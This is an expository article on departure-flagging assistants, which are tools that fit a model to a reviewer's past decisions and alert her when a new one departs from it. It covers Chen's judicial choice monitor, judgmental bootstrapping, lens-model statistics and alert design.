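# AI assistants that flag departures from a reviewer's own past judgments

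## What is a departure-flagging assistant, and where does the idea come from?

A departure-flagging assistant is a computer program that learns from a person's past decisions how she usually decides, and notifies her when a new decision does not fit the pattern. Most decision aids compute an answer and show it, whereas this one only notifies the reviewer that her decision is unusual for her. Since about 2020, writers on courts, management and medical ethics have proposed versions of it, and it could also help people who check the work of AI systems.

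Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company has spent two years approving or rejecting damage reports on her own. One afternoon she approves a report about a burst pipe, and a notice appears on her screen that this approval differs from how she handled similar reports. It lists three earlier burst-pipe reports without photographs, all of which she rejected. It includes no opinion on whether the claim is good. She opens the report again. She may realize that she overlooked the missing photographs and change the approval to a rejection, or she may find a plumber's moisture readings, which none of the earlier reports included, and let the approval stand.

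Seven steps lie behind the notice.

1. The software records each of her decisions together with the facts she had in front of her. The stretch of past decisions that serves for comparison is the reference period.
2. Developers use that record to fit a policy model, a statistical or language model that predicts what this particular reviewer would decide in a given case. It predicts her decision and not the correct one, so nobody has to know which of her past decisions were right.
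3. A new case arrives, and the reviewer decides first, with no prediction on the screen.
4. The software compares her decision with the prediction. If the model gave a 94 percent chance of rejection and she approved, the gap is wide. If it gave 55 percent, there was hardly a pattern to depart from.
5. A wide gap triggers a departure alert, usually with a few of her earlier cases attached. Otherwise nothing appears.
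6. She looks again, and keeps or changes the decision.
7. The software logs the first decision, the alert and the final decision, so that someone can later count how often an alert led her to correct herself.

Psychologists have long fitted policy models to a judge's own past judgments to replace or assist the judge, a practice confusingly called judgmental bootstrapping. Using the model only to flag new judgments that depart from past ones is newer.

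### Noise, slips and bias

The design makes sense only if people are less consistent than they think. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same or equivalent cases. It occurs between people, when two reviewers disagree about the same report, and within a person, when one reviewer treats the same report differently in March and in June. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements of noise within a person. Pathologists who assessed the same biopsy sample at different times produced ratings that correlated at 0.61 (perfect consistency would give 1). Software experts who estimated the same development task more than once gave figures that varied by 71 percent.

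Some of this scatter comes from close calls, where a reviewer might approve one case on Monday, reject a nearly identical one on Thursday and defend both decisions. A departure alert is meant to catch slips, which are decisions that the reviewer would reverse on a second careful look with no change in her standards, as with the missed photographs.

Bias is error in a constant direction, so a perfectly consistent reviewer can still be biased. If the insurance reviewer has always been too hard on tenants, the policy model will reproduce that bias, and her next unfair rejection will match its prediction and raise no alert. If she then treated a tenant fairly, the assistant would flag that decision. Any assistant that compares a reviewer only with her own past judgments has this limitation.

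### Alerts and recommendations

If the insurer had bought a conventional decision aid, the program would have estimated whether the burst-pipe claim was valid and displayed "reject". This is a recommendation, meaning machine advice that states an answer. The reviewer may see it before she decides, or afterwards as a second opinion. Developers normally need examples with known right answers to build such an aid, such as claims that investigators later confirmed or disproved. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also distinguish algorithms that predict correct decisions from algorithms that identify inconsistencies and leave people to fix them.

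The two designs differ on three points. One is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a value or answer they have already seen. Someone who has just read a repair estimate of $9,000 tends to put a higher figure on the damage than someone who has read one of $3,000. A reviewer who sees "reject" before she has formed a view may be influenced in the same way, while the flagging design shows her no suggestion until she has committed to a judgment.

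The design is also meant to keep the reviewer's judgment independent. An organization that pays for a human check wants a judgment that adds something to the machine's output, and a reviewer who has absorbed the machine's answer adds less. The flagging design keeps the machine from influencing her first decision. It is less clear that it keeps her past decisions from influencing her, since the alert shows them to her.

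A reviewer's standards can drift, changing gradually over weeks or months. A record of decisions she made before seeing any advice can show that she now approves reports she would have rejected last year. If she follows a machine's recommendations, the record reflects those as well as her own standards.

Alerts and recommendations are less distinct than their definitions suggest. If a reviewer can only approve or reject, flagging her approval as out of character reveals that the model predicted a rejection. The alert then differs from a recommendation given after her decision mainly in its authority, which rests on her own past practice rather than on a claim about the right answer. When she is setting a price, a prison term or a score out of ten, an alert can leave open how far she should move, and even in which direction.

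### Chen's choice monitor

The fullest statement of the idea comes from research on courts. In *Incremental AI*, the economist Daniel L. Chen (2023) proposed that courts introduce AI in four stages. It starts as a support tool that speeds up existing work, for example by filling in forms. Once judges are used to that, it becomes a "choice monitor", which points out inconsistent choices and reminds the judge of her earlier choices in similar situations. Next it acts as a coach, giving feedback on how past decisions turned out and the patterns in them. Finally, it adds other people's decision histories and serves as a platform for a community of experts.

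Chen's reasons are about judges' motivation. He starts from a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a decision aid widened disparities because judges followed it selectively. The algorithm's own choices would have narrowed them. If judges take advice only when it suits them, better advice will not solve the problem. Chen argues that judges see themselves as moral decision-makers who believe a ruling is right or wrong and reflects on the person who made it, and that an aid should work with this self-image. A judge can dismiss a stranger's formula more easily than her own earlier rulings.

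The same pride could also lead a judge to dismiss the monitor's alerts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, drawing on research in organizational and social psychology, point out that people tend to meet negative feedback with defensiveness and denial, and that they greatly underestimate how inconsistent human judgment is. A judge who believes she is consistent can easily conclude that the software has misread the case. Chen's argument is psychologically plausible, but it does not establish which reaction will prevail.

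In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen lists many inconsistencies in judges' decisions, including the finding that US asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to deny a claim if they granted the previous one. He also suggests that when a model predicts a case's outcome badly, the facts may not strongly favor either decision, which leaves more room for irrelevant influences. A choice monitor gives no alert in such a case, because the policy model's prediction is near even odds and neither decision counts as a departure. The monitor is therefore better suited to catching a tired judge's mistake in a clear case than the influence of the weather on a close one.

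Chen's lecture slides, *Can AI Help Courts be Fair and Just?*, state the scheme more formally. They write a decision as y = f(X) + ε, where y is the outcome, X is the set of legally relevant features of the case and ε is the remaining variation. Another set, W, contains everything that should make no difference, such as race, the weather, the judge's lunchtime or the preceding case. Equal treatment requires that y not depend on W. It also requires that the variance of ε not depend on W, so that one group's cases do not get noisier decisions than another's. A model built on X alone yields what Chen calls the judge's "predicted self". A second model, built on both X and W, estimates whether a deviation from that prediction is likely to be an error. If so, the judge gets a nudge to take more time.

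In this version, the judge starts with a prediction of her own decision as a default, which she can depart from. Chen expects that departing from a default will make her deliberate more consciously. But by the definitions above, a default shown before the decision is a recommendation, even if it comes from her own record, and it brings back the anchoring that flagging is meant to avoid. The departure-flagging assistant keeps Chen's monitor and drops the stage before it.

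Chen also concedes that a judge may have reliable private information that the system lacks, in which case the system would push her toward a worse decision. To address this, he proposes a dialogue in which the AI also learns from the judge.

Chen and Manuel Ramos Maqueda describe the program again in a World Bank case study, part of *Driving Revolutionary Ideas into Practice* by the bank's Development Impact Evaluation group (DIME). In the opening list of stages, the choice monitor highlights inconsistencies. In the closing summary, it instead predicts errors and directs attention with nudges, while the coaching stage points out inconsistencies. A judge's own record is enough to spot an inconsistency, but predicting an error also requires an outside measure of error, such as reversal on appeal.

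Most of this was still a plan. The World Bank's DE JURE (Data and Evidence for Justice Reform) team was developing a tool that would use a judge's written decisions to estimate how she would decide a similar case and give her feedback on changes in her behavior over time. The team's completed trials tested other things. In Chile, it randomly assigned messages that told court managers how their courts performed and how they compared with their peers, and found that court productivity improved. This is evidence that feedback can influence court staff, but it is weak evidence about whether a judge will reconsider a ruling when she learns that it is inconsistent with her earlier ones.

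### Versions for offices and hospitals

Chen had already helped to write a version for managers. *A Better Way to Onboard AI* (Babic, Chen and colleagues, 2020), in *Harvard Business Review*, compared introducing AI to training a new employee, who begins as an assistant and becomes in turn a monitor, a coach and a teammate. BusinessDay's condensed reprint describes the mechanism most plainly. A program learns to forecast a user's decisions, and it flags the discrepancy when she is about to choose something inconsistent with her history. Babic and colleagues expected the most benefit in high-volume work, where people grow tired or distracted. They wanted users to help design the system and so keep a sense of control.

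They also advised companies to write rules on when an employee should follow the AI's instruction and when she should refer it to a superior. This fits poorly with the rest of their advice, because an alert that an employee must obey or escalate becomes a recommendation with a penalty for ignoring it. She may soon learn to avoid alerts by deciding as she always has.

A monthly summary from their coach might reveal that someone is overconfident or unusually averse to losses. The monitor would miss these constant tendencies because each of its alerts concerns a single decision. Xuan Gong's *Reducing Judicial Bias by Using Artificial Intelligence* similarly proposes alerts that warn judges of biases in their own trial histories.

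The medical proposal starts from a case that a transplant surgeon described to the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg. A call woke him at 3 a.m., and he had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) suggests giving such a surgeon an AI trained on her own moral judgments. Researchers would first survey people about which features of patients should and should not matter, then ask each person to decide hundreds of conflicts between two patients and fit a model to those choices. At 3 a.m. the surgeon would form her own view before running the model. Agreement would justify more confidence, and disagreement would give her a reason to stop, reflect and perhaps consult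 an ethics committee.

This is close to a departure alert, except that the surgeon starts the comparison herself instead of being interrupted. The model also learns from hypothetical cases that she judged in calm conditions, so tiredness does not distort its training data as it does real decisions, though she may choose differently when no patient's life depends on her answer. Finally, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias, so that it predicts what she would say if she were better informed and more impartial. That would help with the bias preserved in an uncorrected record, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and the more the model is corrected, the less its predictions reflect the surgeon's own judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that they would be applying standards people already accept, since most participants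 in their surveys agreed that race, gender and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney.

### A related experiment

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues have tested a related design. They asked 643 people online to estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. One group reviewed them one by one. Another did the same with a statistical model's price estimate beside each apartment, which is an ordinary recommendation. Other participants reviewed pairs of apartments. For some of them, the software chose pairs they had ranked differently from how most people would, and it showed only some of this group the reason for the choice.

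Compared with plain review, both the price estimates and the chosen pairs led people to revise more, end up more accurate and agree more closely with one another. The price estimates had the larger effects, but the pairs required no knowledge of true prices. Telling people that their ranking went against the majority's made no significant difference beyond showing them the pair, which suggests that most of the benefit came from a second look at the right cases. However, the software compared participants' judgments with the majority's rather than with their own past judgments, and the experiment measured agreement between people rather than each person's consistency. This software would constantly flag a reviewer whose standards differ from her colleagues' for good reason, while an assistant trained on her own record would not.

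## How much of a reviewer's error is inconsistency, and can a model of the reviewer remove it?

An assistant that compares a reviewer's judgments with her past ones can help only with errors that come from inconsistency. Its benefit is limited by how often she contradicts herself and how much less accurate this makes her. Some psychologists have studied the problem by giving people the same case twice and comparing the answers. Others have fitted a model to a person's judgments and checked whether the model or the person was right more often.

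### How often people contradict themselves

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between a person's two answers to the same case. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on this reliability in professionals who judged realistic versions of the cases they met at work. Some studies repeated cases within one session, while others repeated the whole task after a few days or several months. Average reliability differed between these two kinds of study and among the four areas that supplied most of the research: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. The designs and their quality varied so much that Ashton called knowledge of this basic property of judgment "quite meager".

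The pathologists mentioned earlier rated the same biopsies twice, and their ratings correlated at 0.61. If both ratings were equally noisy, about 61 percent of the variance in either one was stable and 39 percent was scatter. The software experts, whose repeat estimates varied by 71 percent, also had to give a number. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1976 study by Robert Libby that used a yes-or-no question instead. Bank lending officers predicted which of 60 large companies had gone bankrupt. Each officer saw ten of the companies again, either in the same sitting or a week later, and 89 percent of the answers matched. These figures do not mean that bankers are more consistent than pathologists, because a yes-or-no answer hides small fluctuations that a number would show.

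Moral choices have been measured in more detail. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each session. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen, so that people would not remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

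Participants answered most consistently when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistently when the features were evenly split. Those who weighed more features were also less consistent. Much of the inconsistency therefore occurred in close calls, where the assistant flags nothing. The 6 percent figure is a better estimate than the 20 percent figure of how many slips an assistant could catch, although the participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients.

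Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on each participant's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for stable participants. The assistant's policy models would thus be least reliable for the reviewers who contradict themselves most.

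A changed answer may also be a considered change of mind. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) examined sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is right to harm one person to save several. Most changes between the first and second rounds did not persist when participants judged the same dilemmas a third time. Tests of how reflective and open-minded people were did not predict who would change. These changes look more like scatter around a stable view than revisions of it. Such short studies cannot detect gradual changes over months.

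Some inconsistency has an identifiable cause. The asylum judges in Chen's list were two percentage points more likely to deny a claim after granting the previous one. The order of cases has nothing to do with the merits of a claim, so its effect counts as noise even though a statistician can predict it. A judge would not notice such a small effect in her own work, and a departure alert would rarely catch it because it would not make any single denial look out of character.

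### What inconsistency costs

Suppose the insurance reviewer also estimates repair costs. Her estimates are $400 too high on average, which is her bias. Her errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of $300, which is her noise.

Each of her errors is the sum of a constant part, b, and a random part, e, that averages zero. The square of that sum is b² + 2be + e². Over many claims the middle term averages out to zero, which leaves:

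mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

If a reviewer has a bias of $400 and noise of $300, her mean squared error, with amounts in hundreds of dollars, is 4² + 3² = 25. If she became perfectly consistent but kept her bias, it would fall to 16, and her typical error, the square root, would fall from $500 to $400. If her bias were $300 and her noise $400, the total would still be 25, but perfect consistency would reduce it to 9 and her typical error to $300.

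The benefit of consistency therefore depends on the mix of bias and noise. An assistant with access only to her decisions can estimate her noise from repeated cases, but it can't estimate her bias without knowing what the repairs actually cost.

Bias and inconsistency don't add up as neatly in yes-or-no decisions, because an inconsistent reviewer sometimes departs from a bad rule and decides a case correctly. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers who are biased against surprising findings. Researchers with such findings have a better chance with unreliable reviewers, since a consistent reviewer would reject their work every time.

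### Replacing the judge with a model

In judgmental bootstrapping, an analyst removes a judge's noise by removing the judge. (In this literature, a judge is anyone who makes judgments.) Armstrong describes the procedure. An expert makes predictions about a set of real or invented cases. The analyst lists the cues, which are the pieces of information the expert had, and expresses them as numbers. A regression then finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce her predictions:

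Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Y′ is the model's prediction of what the expert would say, each X is a cue, each b is the weight on that cue, and a is a constant. For the insurance reviewer, X₁ might be the area of damaged floor and X₂ the age of the building. The calculation does not use the true repair cost.

The model may beat the expert because her inconsistent errors raise some estimates and lower others, with no steady relation to the cues. The regression averages these errors out and keeps whatever she does regularly, good or bad. Armstrong suggests using at least 20 invented cases or more than 100 real ones, and few cues, because these regressions can seldom handle more than five. He also suggests including cues the expert does not know she uses. For example, an interviewer may believe she is judging only job skills when a candidate's height or accent also affects her judgment.

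One of the earliest attempts to model experts showed that a model can copy them and still predict badly. In the 1910s, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. His model of a typical expert matched the ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The model also showed one reason for this, that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

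The method became known through studies from around 1970. In one, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 experts to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a psychological test. He fitted a model of each expert to 123 patients and tested it on 738 others. The model was more accurate than the expert it copied in 79 percent of cases. Fitting the models to only 86 patients lowered the figure to 72 percent, while fitting them to 215 did not raise it above 79 percent.

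Robyn Dawes, who gave bootstrapping its name, studied admissions to a doctoral program in psychology at the University of Oregon. He fitted a model to the committee's ratings of 384 applicants, using test scores, grades and a few other cues. Its predictions correlated with the committee's ratings at 0.78. The committee had admitted nobody whom the model placed in the lower 55 percent, so admitting someone from that group would have been a clear departure from its practice. After 19 of the admitted students had spent a year in the program, Dawes found that the model's ratings correlated with their progress about twice as strongly as the committee's did. The sample was small, however, and could not include applicants the committee had rejected.

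Armstrong found eleven comparisons between people's forecasts and those of models built to copy them. The model was more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Some of the evidence is weaker than this count suggests. In a well-known study, models of 98 graduate students predicted the grades of 110 new students better than every one of the people they copied, but the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to build them. Libby at first concluded that his bank officers were better than their models, but when Goldberg corrected for severely skewed financial figures, the share of comparisons in which the models were more accurate rose from 23 to 72 percent.

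The one comparison in which models did worse than the people they modeled had by far the largest sample. Interviewers for the Israeli military had rated 26,197 conscripts for their chance of success. Their overall ratings correlated at 0.230 with later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for models of the interviewers. Armstrong attributes the difference to the models applying one of the interviewers' rules too consistently. The interviewers gave credit for independence, but there was little reason to expect independent conscripts to have fewer disciplinary problems. Another possibility is that the interviewers' departures from their own rules reflected some real knowledge about the conscripts. The lens model equation can separate these explanations.

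### The lens model equation

The lens model comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats a person's judgment and the true outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. An analyst fits one regression to the judgments and another to the outcomes, and then compares the two. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation in the form that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964:

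r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

All five quantities are correlations:

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes. It measures how accurate the person is.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the world is from this information.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the linear model of the judge. It measures how consistently she applies her own rule.
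- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high if her rule resembles the one that works.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, which are the parts of the judgments and of the outcomes that the models miss. It is positive if her departures from her own rule tend to go in the direction of the truth.

Replacing the judge with her model sets R_s to 1, so the second term disappears and the model's accuracy is G·R_e. The model applies her rule with perfect consistency but leaves out everything she knew that isn't in the rule.

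Take a reviewer with G = 0.9, R_e = 0.8 and R_s = 0.7. Her model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Her own accuracy depends on C:

| C | Accuracy of the reviewer | Accuracy of her model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

When C is zero, the reviewer's departures from the rule are pure noise, and the model does far better than she does. When C is about 0.50, her departures contain enough knowledge to make up for the noise, and above that she does better than the model.

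A large residual triggers a departure alert. If the reviewer's residuals are mostly slips, the alerts send her back to cases she got wrong. If they come from facts the model lacks, such as the plumber's moisture readings in the burst-pipe claim, the alerts flag her best judgments. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts broken-leg cues. A model that predicts a racehorse's results from its past form will be badly wrong on the day the horse breaks a leg, though anyone at the track can see the injury.

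The same algebra shows that always following the model is rarely the best policy. The residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, so an analyst who knew the true outcomes could calculate how much weight to give the model's prediction and the reviewer's departure from it. In the example with C = 0.3, the best combination keeps about a quarter of each departure and has an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the model and 0.63 for the reviewer. With C = 0.6, it keeps about half, and accuracy rises to 0.80. A reviewer who could tell her slips from her informed departures would do better still, because she could undo the slips entirely and keep the rest. Flagging relies on this ability, but the equation does not show whether people have it.

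R_s can also be low for a reviewer who is consistent. Suppose a reviewer always rejects claims from one dishonest contractor, and the contractor's name is not among the cues. She would give the same answer every time she saw the same claim, yet her R_s would fall because the model could not account for those rejections. Only giving her the same cases again can distinguish a hidden rule from noise. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) gives the example of 16 insurance managers who judged job applicants from files with 66 cues. On applicants held back for testing, the models' predictions correlated with the managers' judgments at 0.45 to 0.70. The paper describes this as low to moderate consistency, but part of the shortfall may come from rules that a linear model cannot represent.

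They also point out that the basic equation contains no term for bias. Correlations ignore differences in averages, so adding $400 to every repair estimate would leave a reviewer's r_a unchanged. The $400 error in the earlier example would not appear in any of the accuracy figures that follow.

### How large the gain is

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics from 78 papers, which covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average achievement was 0.55, and the average accuracy of the models of the judges was 0.64. Mean consistency, R_s, was 0.80. On average, the models were more accurate than the judges in every category of task and judge that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, though their advantage was smallest over experts.

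In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies that gave participants feedback or a chance to learn, to get closer to working conditions, in which people seldom learn how their decisions turned out. This left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models, 532 of experts and 578 of novices. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks.

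| Judges | Judge's accuracy (Karelaia and Hogarth) | Model's accuracy (Karelaia and Hogarth) | Gain (Karelaia and Hogarth) | Gain (Kaufmann and Wittmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

(The experts' gain of 0.01 does not match the difference between the two columns before it because of rounding.)

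Both analyses give a gain close to zero for experts, but they are not independent because they share some studies. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, the 95 percent confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, which is consistent with a small loss or a useful gain. That interval overlaps with the one for novices, so they did not find clear evidence that the benefit depends on expertise.

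Karelaia and Hogarth's figures suggest a reason for the difference. Experts were about as consistent as novices, with an R_s of 0.83 compared with 0.79, but their C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. With the experts' average values in the lens model equation, the break-even point is a C of about 0.23, so their unmodeled knowledge nearly made up for their inconsistency. The true gap in C between experts and novices is uncertain because only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts and many experimental papers did not report C. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that the unreported values were zero, which is reasonable when an experimenter has invented the task and the cues contain everything there is to know.

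The model's advantage was also smaller when judges had to find or interpret the cues themselves (an average gain of 0.05) than when an experimenter gave them the values (0.10). A reviewer reading a claim file has to find and interpret the cues herself. She decides what in the photographs is relevant, and she may notice something that nobody recorded.

The average gain also varied by field. Kaufmann and Wittmann found a gain of 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology, but only 0.02 in business and none in medicine. Much of the psychology gain comes from eight students whose models did far better than they did at guessing other students' attitudes from interviews and written profiles. In the one study that directly compared novices and experts, on four kinds of weather forecast, the models were as accurate as the forecasters.

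These figures are all uncorrected. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the data for measurement error and similar distortions, the overall gain rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and the gain in medicine rose from about zero to 0.35. They take this as a sign that earlier reviews underestimated the method. But a correction this large depends heavily on its assumptions, and Kaufmann and Wittmann caution that the corrected and uncorrected results are not directly comparable. An insurer estimating what an assistant would do for its claims department should start from the smaller, uncorrected figure, because its own reviewers and records will be imperfect too.

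The best current estimate is that replacing experienced reviewers with models of their own judgments would bring a small gain on average. The gain would be larger for people new to the work, for tasks with ready-made cues, and for unusually inconsistent reviewers. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, low consistency was one of the strongest predictors of the model's advantage.

### Consistency without knowledge

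Two experiments isolate the effect of consistency. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records from a consulting firm whose psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. The psychologists rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and combined these into an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did their jobs.

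Yu and Kuncel left the seven ratings as they were and changed only how they combined them. In one simulation, they drew seven random positive weights and applied the same weights to every candidate. In another, they drew new random weights for each candidate. They repeated both 10,000 times for each of three sets of candidates and compared the results with the psychologists' overall ratings. The figures are correlations with later job performance:

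| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, same for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights applied identically to every candidate beat the psychologists in 77 percent of the runs at Company A and in every run for both samples at Company B. In the Company B samples, the psychologists did hardly better on average than random weights that changed from one candidate to the next. The psychologists may also have had information from résumés and conversations beyond the seven ratings, but any benefit from it was too small to show in these results.

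This is the most striking evidence for consistency, but much of it may reflect differences between psychologists rather than inconsistency within each one. Between 23 and 30 psychologists produced the ratings in each sample, and Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to analyze each psychologist separately. If one psychologist always favored leadership and another always favored motivation, their pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each psychologist were perfectly consistent. A single set of weights removes both kinds of variation, but an assistant that compares each psychologist's judgments with her own past ones would leave the differences between psychologists in place.

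In a response to *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, Doherty and colleagues object to counting steady differences between judges as a form of noise. They argue that a steady policy reflects a person's goals, training and experience, and that two people with different policies may have an honest difference of opinion. An assistant that flags departures from a reviewer's own past judgments fits this view because it leaves the reviewer's policy in place, but for the same reason we cannot credit it with the full gain that Yu and Kuncel measured.

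*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of bootstrapping, and the experiment models each person separately. The researchers asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and one in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. In one of two conditions, the control, participants relied on their own knowledge. In the other, they first picked one of 18 large American metropolitan areas and saw its temperature curve while they made their estimates.

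Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve monthly estimates for each city, without using any real temperatures, and compared the 4,320 curves with the original estimates. Someone who guessed 60 degrees for April, 75 for May and 66 for June would get a curve without the bump in May.

The smoothing reduced the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit in the control condition and by 0.63 degrees with the American curve on the screen. These are improvements of about 5 percent on average errors of 16.1 and 12.7 degrees. The gain was largest for Southern Hemisphere cities, with no clear gain for American ones. Seeing an American city's curve, which is close to an ordinary recommendation, reduced the average error by 3.4 degrees, more than four times as much as the smoothing did.

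Most of the error in this task would therefore remain even if each participant were perfectly consistent. A participant who forgets that July is winter in Sydney will be consistently wrong, and a model of her estimates will repeat the mistake. The participants were also amateurs who each gave only twelve estimates per city, all in one sitting. An experienced reviewer with a record of thousands of decisions may have a different mix of errors, though the meta-analyses give little reason to expect a larger share of her error to be noise.

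### From replacement to alerts

These studies all compare a person with a model that replaces her. None tests whether alerting her and leaving the decision to her would bring the same gain.

The assistant would probably improve accuracy less than a replacement model would, because it responds only to large departures, while the model corrects every judgment, including thousands of small deviations. If the reviewer's departures follow a bell curve, the largest tenth account for about 44 percent of their variance. If the assistant flags only those and she adopts the model's prediction each time, her accuracy in the earlier example with C = 0 would rise from 0.50 to about 0.57, compared with 0.72 for the model alone. More frequent alerts would narrow the gap but interrupt her more often.

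Flagging departures may improve on the model alone, which discards all of them. If the reviewer recognizes which flagged decisions rest on something the model could not see, she can keep those and correct the others. Serious slips and broken-leg cues should both be most common among large departures. However, C is an average over all of a person's judgments, so it doesn't show how many of the largest departures fall into each group.

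The closest evidence on people who still make the decisions themselves comes from studies of cognitive feedback, in which a researcher shows judges how much weight they have been giving to each cue. Doherty and colleagues consider this much more effective for learning complex tasks than telling people the right answer after each case. Karelaia and Hogarth, however, found no evidence that it improves performance. In their data, people learned more when a researcher told them how the cues related to the outcome. They compared results across different studies, with only 25 tasks that used cognitive feedback and 10 that used none, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Cognitive feedback also describes a judge's general habits, which she must then apply to each case herself, whereas an alert concerns one decision that she can still change.

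People seem able to recognize their own habits when they see them. In a study that Doherty and colleagues describe, accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and the researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to features of the jobs. Eleven students later came back and tried to pick out their own set of weights from those of 40 people, and seven succeeded. The chance of seven or more succeeding by random guessing was about two in a billion. In another study, union and management negotiators had to state their priorities in their own words and numbers, and the weights they reported did not closely match the ones they had used.

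A reviewer may therefore accept an alert's description of how she usually decides, even if she could not have produced it herself. But she still has to work out whether her current decision is a slip, which the students did not have to do.

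## How does the assistant learn a reviewer's policy and decide when to raise an alert?

A reviewer who receives an alert has to work out whether she made a mistake. The share of alerts that catch real mistakes depends on how well the policy model predicts her decisions and on the threshold, which sets how unlikely a decision must be before the software alerts her. If the model predicts poorly or the threshold is badly set, she will spend her time rechecking decisions that were right.

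### Predicting from the facts of the case

The regression used in judgmental bootstrapping predicts a number. For approve-or-reject decisions, developers can use logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum of the cues into a probability:

P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Suppose the insurance reviewer's record yields a constant of −0.4, a weight of 0.6 for a claim above $5,000 and a weight of 2.6 for missing photographs. A large claim with photographs then has a z of 0.2 and a 55 percent predicted chance of rejection, while a large claim without them has a z of 2.8 and a 94 percent chance.

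Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used probabilities of this kind to measure how unusual a decision is. They trained models on hospital records to predict which drugs and laboratory tests physicians would order for a patient, and then scored the physicians' actual decisions:

anomaly score = 1 − P(decision given the case)

If the insurance reviewer approves the large claim without photographs, her decision has a predicted probability of 6 percent, so it scores 0.94. With photographs, approval scores 0.55 and rejection 0.45, so neither is unusual for her. The system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hauskrecht and colleagues scored each decision against the patient's condition on two successive days and used the lower score, so an order that looked odd on Monday but fitted the patient's condition on Tuesday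 raised no alert.

The researchers' records supplied 9,282 features per patient, far too many for one model, so they limited the model for each type of order to at most 15 groups of related features, such as all the measurements of a patient's platelet count. They tested every model on cases it had not seen and discarded nearly 40 percent for predicting physicians' orders too poorly. A reviewer's assistant could likewise stay silent on types of cases in which it cannot predict her judgments.

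A single reviewer produces far fewer decisions than a hospital, so Armstrong's advice to use few cues and more than 100 real cases still applies. A small regression is also easy to inspect, because the reviewer can read the weights and object if one does not look like her rule. The method's main weakness is that it uses only facts that someone has entered as numbers or categories.

### Finding the most similar past cases

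Another approach searches the reviewer's record for the cases most like the new one instead of using weights. If she rejected 18 of the 20 nearest cases, the predicted chance of rejection is 90 percent. The search also supplies the earlier cases that the alert displays.

Whether an alert is useful depends heavily on how the software measures similarity. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, showed that an image classifier can be highly accurate and still retrieve "similar" examples that look quite different to people. An alert with such examples would not persuade a reviewer, who would see three unrelated claims and conclude that the software had made a mistake.

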